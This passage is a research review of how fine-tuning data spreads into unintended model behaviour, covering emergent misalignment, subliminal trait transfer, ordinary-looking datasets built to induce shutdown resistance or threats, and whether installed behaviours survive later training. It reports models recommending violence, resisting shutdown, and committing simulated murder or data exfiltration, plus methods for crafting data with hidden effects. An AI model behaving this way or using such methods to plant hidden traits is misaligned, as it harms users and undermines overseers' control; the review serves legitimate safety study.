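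Models often generalise too little from facts they learn through fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then tested them on questions that required an inference from it. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly when the information was in the prompt. As with the boxes, writing the wanted generalisation into the examples helped. Fine-tuning improved when the researchers put the facts in a prompt, had a model draw inferences from them, and added those inferences to the training data.

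### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security flaws. On questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes recommended violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the original researchers had picked because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. A control model fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect.

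Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the result in GPT-4o. Misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on their own test of 240 unfinished sentences and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. Given the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", a DeepSeek model fine-tuned on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the same model fine-tuned on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

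Other kinds of bad answers have the same effect. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the wrong sets produced misaligned answers in a 44-prompt test, but fine-tuning on the correct sets did not. After training on wrong car advice, the model suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

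Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on cartoonishly wrong ones. The misalignment was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o with no safety training, so a loss of trained refusals cannot fully explain it.

### Personas as an explanation

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal values down into separate features, in this case about 2.1 million. They looked for features that had become more active after fine-tuning, then amplified or suppressed them. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment is most active on text in which morally questionable characters speak. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

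Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and could use them to raise misalignment in a normal model to as much as 62%. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

These results suggest that a pretrained model can write as many kinds of speaker, and that bad examples shift probability towards the kinds who would give bad advice. Suppose a malicious speaker starts with 0.1% of the probability and is 50 times as likely as the usual assistant to give a certain kind of wrong answer. If the model updated by Bayes' rule, two such answers would multiply the malicious speaker's odds by 2,500 and raise its probability to about 71%. Gradient training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but it also shifts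 the model towards whatever makes the examples more probable.

A speaker who is malicious only about cars would explain the bad car advice equally well, without affecting answers on other subjects. The persona account therefore also has to assume that training reaches a broadly malicious speaker more easily. This is plausible, since fiction contains many villains and few characters who are malicious about only one subject. Wang and colleagues found some support for it when they trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning. Rewarding the model for wrong answers also produced broad misalignment, even though a single reward carries much less information than a written example. The spillover bound gives only a minimum size for side effects, whereas the persona account also predicts what they will be like.

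### Traits that the examples never mention

Harmless examples can also have broad side effects. In later work on "weird generalization", Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century. The persona account fits this case too, because a 19th-century writer is much more likely than a modern one to use the old names. Someone who recognised the names might have guessed the effect.

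In subliminal learning, the training data gives a reader no such clue. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat", and may add cat puns. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

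The numbers can carry the trait because the instruction slightly changes the probability of everything the teacher writes. For a prompt x and an answer y, the change is

log p(y | instruction, x) − log p(y | x)

If the instruction raises the log-probability of the answers by an average of 0.05 nats, the difference is too small to notice in one answer but adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 answers. Someone with the teacher model could compute this sum, but only for a trait they already suspected. One method for building datasets with hidden effects uses the same formula to score the examples in an ordinary dataset and keeps those with the highest scores.

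The student can acquire a trait other than the teacher's own. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that the student often became more likely to name a colour related to the teacher's. It is also unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to the LoRA training method. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so the results for its models are hard to use as a test of this claim.

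The same hidden signal can have opposite effects, depending on the data used in later training. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) trained small models on numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls. The training program keeps a running average of recent gradients to smooth its updates. Xu copied only this average into a matching model that had trained on neutral numbers. The second model's outputs did not change at first, but further training without owl data gradually made it differ from a copy that had not received the average.

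Xu also designed three ways of continuing the training from the same stored signal. One raised the model's preference for owls, one lowered it by the same amount and one left it almost unchanged. The preference rose in 29 of 42 ordinary, randomly ordered continuations and fell in the other 13. These models had at most about a billion parameters. Between datasets, the running average matters only if a developer carries it over from one to the next. Within a single training run, however, it can make the side effects of some examples depend on the examples that come after them.

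### Predicting side effects by reading the data

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) generated 6,575 of them, each with about 150 prompts and answers. They chose eight target behaviours, such as threatening the user, resisting shutdown and answering as if in the 19th century, and searched for datasets that cause these behaviours but don't look as if they would. In one method, a language model repeatedly revised a short description of a dataset. After each revision, they generated the examples, fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on them and measured its behaviour. They kept the descriptions that best combined the target behaviour with ordinary-looking data.

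A model judge rated many of the datasets as natural as real post-training data. One consisted of everyday questions and answers with no sign of distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. The researchers also trained five other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the datasets increased the target behaviour in all five.

To see whether people could predict the effects, they asked machine-learning researchers to read 64 of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did the same:

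| What counts as correct | Random guess | Researchers | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour that the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the target behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

About 67% of the datasets made the trained model more likely to resist shutdown, so always predicting that result would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did. The model judge usually predicted it when it missed the target, and most of its additional correct answers came from this prediction. Its 86% is therefore less impressive than it looks. Its 57% on the target behaviours is better evidence that it could detect something in the data that people missed.

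This collection provides little evidence about how often surprising effects arise by accident, because the researchers searched for them deliberately. Many of the effects were also modest, and some did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training. The datasets that were hardest to predict were less likely to affect all five other models. Of the datasets that all three model judges got wrong, 53% affected all five, compared with 84% of those they got right.

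Accidental side effects occur in deployed models. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes an automated search that found unintended behaviours in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. A second tool traced many such behaviours in Tülu 3, whose training data are public, to specific patterns in the post-training data. The tracing was possible because the behaviours were already known, whereas a curator who reads a dataset before training doesn't know what to look for.

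### How many flawed examples are enough

A curated dataset is more likely to contain some bad examples than to consist entirely of them, so Wang and colleagues built datasets of 6,000 answers that mixed correct and flawed ones. GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of the health advice answers were subtly wrong. With code, it became mildly misaligned when 75% of the answers were flawed.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, and found higher thresholds. Flawed code had no effect on their test of unrelated questions, even at 90%. For finance and law, the rates of harmful answers to such questions were:

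| Share of flawed examples | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% |

The paper describes modest amounts of flawed data both as insignificant and as causing a dramatic decline. For unrelated questions, the table supports only the first description. The models also answered at temperature 0, always choosing the most probable token, so a harmful answer with a probability of 10% would rarely show up. The zeros therefore don't rule out a smaller shift.

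The model's answers on the task it was trained for got worse before its behaviour elsewhere did. When half the code examples were flawed, 10% of its answers to programming questions were poor or dangerous, compared with 3% when a tenth were flawed. When half the legal examples contained obvious errors, 6% of its legal answers were dangerous. In both cases it gave no harmful answers to unrelated questions. A curator who tests a model on the intended task may therefore notice bad data before it affects the model's other behaviour.

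Neither study gives a safe limit for small datasets. Both kept the total at 6,000 examples, so 25% always meant 1,500 flawed examples, and the results can't show whether the share or the number of flawed examples matters. Wang and colleagues also point out that deliberate poisoning has worked with much smaller shares.

### Where emergent misalignment fails to appear

Emergent misalignment is much less common in open models than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned than their secure-code copies in both runs. Three others were significantly more misaligned in only one run. Across all the models, including GPT-4o, the effect correlated with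 model size (r = 0.67). It was also larger in models that started out better aligned, since they had more room to become misaligned.

However, the result depends on the kind of data. Wang and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues, who found that models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues, who found no emergent misalignment in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 after training on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data. Small models can therefore become misaligned too, and insecure code may be a relatively weak trigger.

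Stopping training early often prevented emergent misalignment, which appeared in seven of the runs with open models. In five of these, stopping before the misalignment became statistically significant kept at least 90% of the coding skill. In the other two, it kept 75% and 87%. The researchers could not save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of the performance on the task. Early stopping requires testing each saved version for misalignment, and a version with no statistically significant misalignment may still have some. With medical data, where the task is closer to the unwanted behaviour, early stopping avoided untruthful answers in only 67% of cases.

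### Harmless data and unreliable scores

Some apparent emergent misalignment may not be caused by flawed examples. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned. Training on scatological answers produced a rate of 4.52%. These rates are close to the 6% that Betley and colleagues found on their 48 questions, although the models and scoring methods differed.

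Rescoring identical answers with different judges and cut-offs produced misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. A difference of a few points between two studies can therefore come entirely from the scoring.

A larger comparison suggests that harmless data don't usually have this effect. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. They used 3,202 prompts to test the models for eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination, and left out any prompt from the same field as the training data. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment.

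These findings are compatible because the controls were trained on ordinary good answers, while Gupta and colleagues deliberately used unusual ones. Training on answers that are very improbable under the base model may disturb other behaviour even if nothing is wrong with the answers, as happened with the bird names. Domingues and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which of the eight behaviours had changed, so a model with a low overall rate can still show a large increase in one kind of harm.

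### The training objective

The loss function can also limit how far a change spreads. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, trained models on harmless material, including mathematics and legal reasoning, with six different objectives. One adds a penalty for moving away from the original model p:

loss = task loss + λ · KL(p_θ ‖ p)

Another, ORPO, combines ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a term that makes a preferred answer more probable than a rejected one.

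The researchers measured how strongly each model endorsed statements typical of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training, endorsement had clearly increased with standard supervised fine-tuning but had not increased significantly with ORPO or the KL penalty. If each example has 500 tokens, this is roughly 800 to 1,600 examples, so the choice of training objective can matter for a small curated dataset. Constraining the shift also reduced skill. At 800,000 tokens, one model trained with ORPO solved 60% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 73.5% for an objective without such a constraint.

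The evidence on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, is less clear. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the objectives hardly differed. With more training, the success rate of one well-known jailbreak rose most under standard fine-tuning and least under ORPO. But across all five jailbreaks and all amounts of maths training, the average success rate was highest under the KL penalty, at 11.5%, compared with 8.5% under standard fine-tuning and 6.8% under ORPO. On the other three datasets, the differences between the six objectives were within the margin of error. ORPO had an advantage because Vennemeyer and colleagues gave it unsafe answers as rejected examples, which standard fine-tuning never received.

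Changing the training prompts can have a similar effect to changing the objective. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model learns to show it only on request. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a test in GPT-4.1-mini where this cut emergent misalignment from about 20% to about 3%, although targeted prompts could still bring the behaviour back. In the boxed-answer experiment, an added sentence had the opposite effect, making a behaviour spread to new prompts.

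### Which factors predict spread

The content of the examples has the largest measured effect. One sentence changed the rate of boxed answers by 84 points, and the choice between code and medical data changed one model's misalignment by about 42 points. Model size and the number of training steps are useful predictors once the data are known to be risky, but the evidence for size comes mostly from correlations among models that also differ in other ways. The training objective matters mainly in longer training, and nobody has compared all six objectives on the datasets that cause emergent misalignment.

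Measurements inside the model may give an earlier warning than tests of its answers. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the feature for morally questionable characters was clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were flawed, although the model gave no misaligned answers in their tests. The feature was also among the top 100 when the researchers ranked features only by how much they changed on the training data, so it might be possible to find such a feature without knowing which side effect to expect.

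## Experiments on whether a shift survives later training

After fine-tuning gives a model a new behaviour, developers often train it again, for instance to add a skill or suit a particular customer. Several groups have tested how much of the behaviour this later training removes and what developers can do beforehand to preserve it.

### The wash-out test

In a wash-out test, researchers train a behaviour into a model, then continue training the model on harmless, unrelated data. At intervals they measure both the behaviour and some general ability, such as answering science questions. They need the second measurement because a behaviour can also vanish when training damages the model as a whole.

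Let a be the rate of the behaviour before installation, b the rate just after it, and c the rate after the later training. Then

share of the change lost = (c − b) / (a − b)

Suppose fine-tuning cuts a model's rate of harmful actions from 40% to 10%, and later training raises it to 25%. The later training has then reversed half of the reduction.

Measurements of how much of a shift survives later training can mislead without a control. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested several methods that make models less likely to follow cues in the prompt. After 125 further training steps on harmless instructions, Google's Gemma models seemed to have lost between 19% and 45% of the improvement, depending on the method. But training on the same instructions also increased cue following in the original model, which had not been trained with any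 of these methods. After subtracting that increase, the loss was within random variation of zero for every method.

### Midtraining on a written specification

Chloe Li and colleagues introduced Model Spec Midtraining in 2026. The method trains a model first on synthetic documents about a specification, which describes how the model should think and behave, and then on example answers that follow the specification. They applied the method to Qwen3-32B with a philosophical specification about impermanence that aims to reduce self-interested misbehaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote the example answers.

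Li and colleagues present midtraining as a way to make alignment training generalise better. They compared it with fine-tuning alone and released a model of each kind, but did not report tests of general ability. De la Fuente and Conmy tested both models on GPQA, the set of hard science questions, and on scenarios where a model acting as an agent could commit murder or exfiltrate data (secretly send it out):

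| Model | Murder | Exfiltration | Average | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.7% | 20.0% | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 8.7% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 56.6% |

The original Qwen3-32B misbehaved in 40% to 46% of the scenarios and scored about 70% on GPQA. Both versions behaved much better than the original but lost some of its ability. Midtraining lowered average misbehaviour only because it eliminated exfiltration, while the murder rate was slightly higher.

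In the wash-out test, both models received the same further training on generic instructions, with answers written by Qwen3-32B itself. Their GPQA scores recovered, but their misbehaviour rose again. As mentioned earlier, the model with fine-tuning alone lost up to 88% of the installed change in this test, and the midtrained model lost up to 39%.

These figures come from single training runs and depend on the grader and the testing session. In another comparison, a gap of 8.3 percentage points between two models shrank to 0.2 when De la Fuente and Conmy tested both in the same session. The cause of the gap in the wash-out test is also uncertain. The midtrained model received more training on the specification, as well as a different kind, so the extra training could explain part of its resistance.

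### Replay during and after fine-tuning

Replay can repair the damage to general ability, but its timing determines whether the new behaviour survives. De la Fuente and Conmy took 9,963 of the Claude-written examples and added 2,956 generic instructions that Qwen3-32B had answered itself, so that replay made up about 23% of the mixture:

| Training | GPQA | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 70% | 40–46% |
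| Claude-written examples only | 48% | about 2% |
| Replay mixed in from the start | 69% | 4% |
| Replay added afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Mixing in replay from the start preserved nearly all of the model's ability and nearly all of the new behaviour, whereas adding it afterwards restored the ability but erased the behaviour. The figures for mixed replay are averages over three runs, but the last row comes from a separate, earlier series of runs, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact numbers.

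The results differ because the loss covers different examples in each case. In a mixture, any update that improves the generic answers at the expense of the new behaviour raises the loss on the 77% of examples that teach that behaviour, so training has to find weights that suit both. When replay comes afterwards, the loss doesn't penalise forgetting the behaviour. The replay answers also come from the original model, so training on them moves the fine-tuned model back towards it.

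Adding generic instructions was not enough by itself to preserve the model's ability. When Claude Sonnet answered the same 2,956 instructions, the model trained on the mixture scored 39% on GPQA, compared with 72% with Qwen's own answers in the matching run. Misbehaviour stayed below 2% in both cases. Much of the lost ability came from the model failing to finish its answers. After one run on Claude-written examples alone, it gave a final answer to 71% of the GPQA questions, compared with 98% for the original model, and mixed replay raised this to 96%.

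### Repeated solutions make a skill fragile

Models usually train on a small dataset several times over. The s1 recipe for mathematical reasoning uses each of its 1,000 examples five times, and LIMO uses its set 15 times. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) tested whether this repetition affects how well a skill survives later training.

The experiment used Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved about 95% of the test problems if it reasoned first. Sheikh trained LoRA adapters on the model's own correct solutions to other problems, so the training taught no new mathematics. It mainly taught the model to reason before answering, which it did in 39% of its answers before training and in all of them afterwards. Three copies received the same number of updates:

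- The drilled copy saw 579 solutions to 579 problems, about eight times each.
- The once-trained copy saw 4,480 solutions to 4,480 problems, once each.
- The fresh-solution copy saw the drilled copy's 579 problems about eight times each, with a different correct solution each time.

Sheikh then continued training each adapter on data unrelated to mathematics. In the mildest version, this was one pass through 8,544 everyday instructions. Two harsher versions made 20 updates at three times the learning rate, either on instructions or on puzzles with bare answers. The table gives accuracy when Sheikh made each model reason before answering:

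| Copy | Before later training | One pass of instructions | Faster updates, instructions | Faster updates, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematical training | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

Accuracy before the later training did not reveal the difference. The fresh-solution copy saw the same few problems as the drilled one and lost nothing, so the damage came from repeating the texts. Rerunning the experiment with new problems and random seeds gave the same ranking. But in the faster test on instructions, the drilled copy lost 12.6 to 61.1 points more than the once-trained copy, and none of Sheikh's earlier measurements predicted the size of this gap.

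The adapter itself may amplify the damage. A small update to LoRA's two factors, B and A, changes the weights by about

ΔW ≈ B·ΔA + ΔB·A

Each update moves the weights farther when the adapter's factors are larger. In the drilled adapter, B had grown to about twice its size in the once-trained adapter, and five later updates moved the weights 2.4 times as far. When Sheikh merged the drilled adapter into the model and started a new one, the pass through the instructions did no damage. With the faster updates on instructions, the drilled copy still lost 9.4 points more than the once-trained one, so merging removed only part of the fragility. De la Fuente and Conmy also found more wash-out when they continued training an existing adapter than when they merged it and started another.

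Replay helped here too. When Sheikh replaced 6.25% of each later batch with the original solutions, the drilled copy's accuracy after the faster updates rose from 59.3% to 91.5% on instructions and from 22.5% to 55.8% on puzzles.

These results apply to a skill the model already had. Sheikh also taught the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, which it could hardly do within the token limit. The drilled copy solved 38% of new problems, compared with 66% for the once-trained copy. A gentle later stage of training cost the fresh-solution copy the most points, and the faster updates on instructions wiped out the skill in all three copies. Fresh solutions therefore protected an existing skill but not a new one. The s1 and LIMO models were also trained with full fine-tuning instead of adapters, so they may be less fragile than the drilled copy.

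### Exposure during pretraining

A developer who controls pretraining can introduce the curated data at that stage. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) mixed part of the fine-tuning data into pretraining in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. Their main models had 135 million parameters and trained on about 10 billion tokens of web text. In one series of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the models on texts about music until the loss on held-out music texts stopped improving, then trained them on chemistry texts.

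Right after the music stage, all the models had nearly the same loss on music, regardless of how much of it they had seen in pretraining. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music in pretraining had forgotten less of it.

These models had also trained on more music in total, so Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed budget in which each model trained on every music text exactly once, in either pretraining or fine-tuning. Saving all the texts for fine-tuning gave the best result immediately afterwards, but moving some of them into pretraining worked best after the chemistry stage. Early exposure also improved retention in models with a billion parameters, and when the researchers fine-tuned on instructions instead of music.

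Feng and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network, in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights, u·v. The gradient for u is proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to u. If both are zero, neither can change, so training never switches the feature on. Pretraining on web text alone leaves music-only features at zero, so fine-tuning on music has to change features that other texts also use. Chemistry training then overwrites these changes. Including a little music in pretraining can switch on the music-only features, which chemistry training doesn't change because chemistry texts don't use them. Weights in real networks are rarely exactly zero, so the theory shows how early exposure could help but not how much.

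The smallest music dataset had 30 million tokens, about 60 times as many as 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each. A curator with only 1,000 examples might therefore have to write more documents on the same subject, as in Model Spec Midtraining.

The order of the pretraining data also matters. For *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues trained small transformers on short artificial biographies based on rules such as "anyone named Bob is a builder". For one group of models, 40% of the biographies broke the rules throughout pretraining. For the other, the share rose from 5% to 80%, but the total number of violations was the same. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on only biographies that followed the rules.

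When the models wrote biographies freely afterwards, both groups almost never broke the rules. But when a prompt introduced Bob and stopped just before his job, models trained early on mostly correct biographies were less likely to give a wrong job. The effect of the early data, visible only with targeted prompts, had outlasted both a period of training on mostly rule-breaking biographies and the later correction.

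Such effects may be stronger in small models than in large ones. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that early data can make later data harder to learn, but much less so in large models. For small models, it proposes replacing a few early training updates with updates on samples of the later data, which resembles early exposure.

### A trait copied through ten generations

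In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shift survives when one model's outputs train the next, extending subliminal learning from one step to ten. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 90 answers that favoured owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every output that contained words, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, and had that copy write the numbers for the next copy.

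The first model mentioned owls in every answer to 20 prompts about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. More than half of the decline came in the first step, the only one where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. The rate then fell more and more slowly, and ten generations are too few to show whether it would reach zero.

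Every generation began from a fresh copy, so the experiment measures how well a trait passes from one model to the next, not how well one model keeps it through further training. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because an unusually large share of the first model's outputs had passed the filter, so the rates may not be typical.

The behaviour also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. All the models had been trained with Qwen's default prompt, and when the researchers removed it, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls. But the trait was still present in their internal activations, which differed from the original model's in the same direction as the owl-trained models' did. When the researchers added one student's average difference to the original model's activations, that model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers,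 even without the system prompt.

### Reversing emergent misalignment

Some early studies of emergent misalignment found that a small amount of training on good answers could reverse it. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. A model judge rated Qwen2.5's answers to eight harmless questions.

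The first stage made the model misaligned. In the second, just 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and the third stage hardly raised it again. The brief correction seemed to have made the model immune to further misalignment.

However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths of the two sets of answers, the apparently instant recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of training on risky advice made the model misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

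Answer length could matter in two ways. Longer answers contain more tokens, so 40 long examples provide more training than 40 short ones. The model may also have learned to write longer answers, which the judge might rate as safer. Either way, the number of examples needed to reverse a behaviour means little unless the two datasets differ only in the behaviour they teach.

Huang and colleagues found faster relearning after a reversal, and the same happened with emergent misalignment. This suggests that some effects of the bad training remained after training on good answers, even though the models' behaviour had improved within a few steps.

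### Three changes that look like reversion

A trained behaviour can fade because the model has returned to its base distribution, because it has moved towards whatever the new data favour, or because the later training has suppressed a behaviour that the model can still recover. The behaviour score may fall by the same amount in each case, so telling them apart takes other measurements:

| Change | How to detect it |
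|---|---|
| Return to the base distribution | On varied prompts, the KL divergence from the base model falls |
| Move towards the new data | With new data of a different style, the outputs shift in a different direction |
| Suppression | A little retraining restores the behaviour much faster than a model without that history learns it |

More than one of these can occur in the same model. The wash-out test on Qwen3-32B can't separate the first two, because the original model wrote the new answers, so imitating them is the same as returning to the original. A test using answers in an unfamiliar style would be more informative, especially if researchers also measured distances to earlier versions of the model, as Bach and colleagues did.

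Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, provide a mechanism for the move towards new data. They distinguish collision, in which a few training tokens strongly contradict the model's confident predictions, from erosion, in which many weak conflicts add up. For a training token y, they measure the risk of collision by

energy = 1 − 2·p(y) + Σᵢ p(i)²

where p(i) is the model's probability for token i. If the model gives 99% to one token and 0.5% to the token in the training text, the energy is about 1.97, close to the maximum of 2. If it has no strong expectation, the energy is about 1, and if it already expects the right token, the energy is near zero.

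Removing the updates with extreme energy reduced collision but not erosion, the gradual shift of a model towards the response format of the new data. Separating that format from the content of the new task reduced erosion, and the model still learned the task. In this case, the old behaviour faded because the model was learning a new format, which may be unrelated to its pretraining.

The clearest evidence of suppression comes from Sheikh's drilled models. After the later training, they often stopped reasoning after a few lines or repeated themselves. After the instructions, five updates on new mathematical solutions closed 98% of the gap to the once-trained copy. The same updates barely changed the once-trained copy, so they were restoring an ability the drilled models still had. Twenty updates on reasoning that contained almost no mathematics worked equally well. Adding the word "Wait"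 whenever the models stopped too early recovered 41% of the extra loss after the instructions and only 6.5% after the puzzles, which on its own might suggest that they had lost the ability.

A test that lets the model answer freely can miss a shift that survived later training. After the faster updates on instructions, none of Sheikh's models reasoned unprompted, and the drilled and once-trained copies were only about 10 points apart. When Sheikh made them reason first, the gap was 35 points. Free answers show a model's default behavior, and forced reasoning shows how well it can still do the task, but only retraining showed that the drilled copy's ability was recoverable.

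Looking at the weights alone can be equally misleading. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes edits to the weights of five models that removed refusals or shortened answers. After further training, the researchers checked separately whether the new behaviour persisted and whether the edit was still there, and found that the original behaviour could return while the edit remained. Later changes elsewhere in a network can apparently compensate for the edit.

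### How the results compare with elasticity

The rapid loss of fine-tuned behaviours is consistent with the elasticity theorem. So is the advantage of midtraining, which adds data about the behaviour and therefore lowers the size ratio on which the theorem depends. But Qwen3-32B had been post-trained before either experiment, so a model that returns to its original misbehaviour rate is returning to an assistant's behaviour, which may not resemble its pretraining distribution.

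Several other results depend on factors that the size ratio leaves out. In the fixed-budget experiment on early exposure, every model saw the same texts the same number of times, so the ratio was identical. Some models still forgot more than others, and they differed only in when they saw the texts. The ratio also leaves out the variety of the examples, which affected how fast Huang and colleagues' models lost their safety, even when the later data were everyday instructions unrelated to safety.

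Sheikh's result for the drilled copy is harder to explain as a pull back towards the pretrained model. The copy solved 22.5% of the problems after the updates on puzzles, while the model without mathematical training solved 91.7% after the same updates. The later training pushed the copy's accuracy far below where it had started, whereas a return to the pretrained model would have left it above 90%.

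Xu notes that earlier work found that deliberately implanted behaviours can survive later safety training. The theory does not strictly exclude this, because a dataset's average fit can change while some behaviours it taught remain. But it gives no way to predict which behaviours will last.

In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) report resistance to change in content moderation decisions. They asked two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to decide whether a platform should remove or allow a post, first without a policy and then with one that was stricter or more permissive. A strict written policy on medical claims changed only 10% of Llama-3.1-8B's earlier decisions to allow a post. Fine-tuning on examples of the policy raised this to 45%. For a strict policy on hate speech, fine-tuning changed 21% of decisions, fewer than the 48% changed by the written policy.

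These figures probably exaggerate the resistance. Barreto and colleagues treated every post the model had originally allowed as one it should remove under the strict policy, even though a ban on offensive language would leave most inoffensive posts in place. After fine-tuning, Llama changed its decision on 75% of the hateful posts it had allowed and 79% of the offensive ones, but on only 5% of those that were neither, which suggests that it had mostly learned the policy. Some of the fine-tuning sets for medical claims also had only about 520 examples instead of the planned 1,500. At least one consisted mostly of posts to remove, which could have made a permissive policy harder to learn.

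## What laboratories report from training their own models

Most models that people use have gone through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a curated dataset is one of many influences on their output. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published experiments on this kind of training, which can show whether an effect seen in small experiments also appears at full scale and alongside other training. But these companies are studying their own models, often with in-house tests, and outsiders can't repeat the work without the weights and the exact data.

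Comparing two released models reveals little about what caused their differences. OpenAI reports in *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also reports making alignment improvements at stages from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how much any one dataset contributed. Experiments that change only one stage of training are more useful for identifying causes.

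### Which stage sets a model's behaviour

For *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, published in June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on the Gemini fine-tuning data. To see what later stages such as reinforcement learning contribute, they compared the results with the production models, which had also gone through those stages. Each model's two versions behaved very similarly in ethical dilemmas, on harmful requests, on a coding task that invites cheating and on 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

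The team concludes that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour, and warns that this may not hold for other model families or future versions. It does not disclose the size of the fine-tuning dataset. Reinforcement learning could also contribute indirectly if a model trained with it wrote the fine-tuning answers, because those answers could pass on that model's behaviour.

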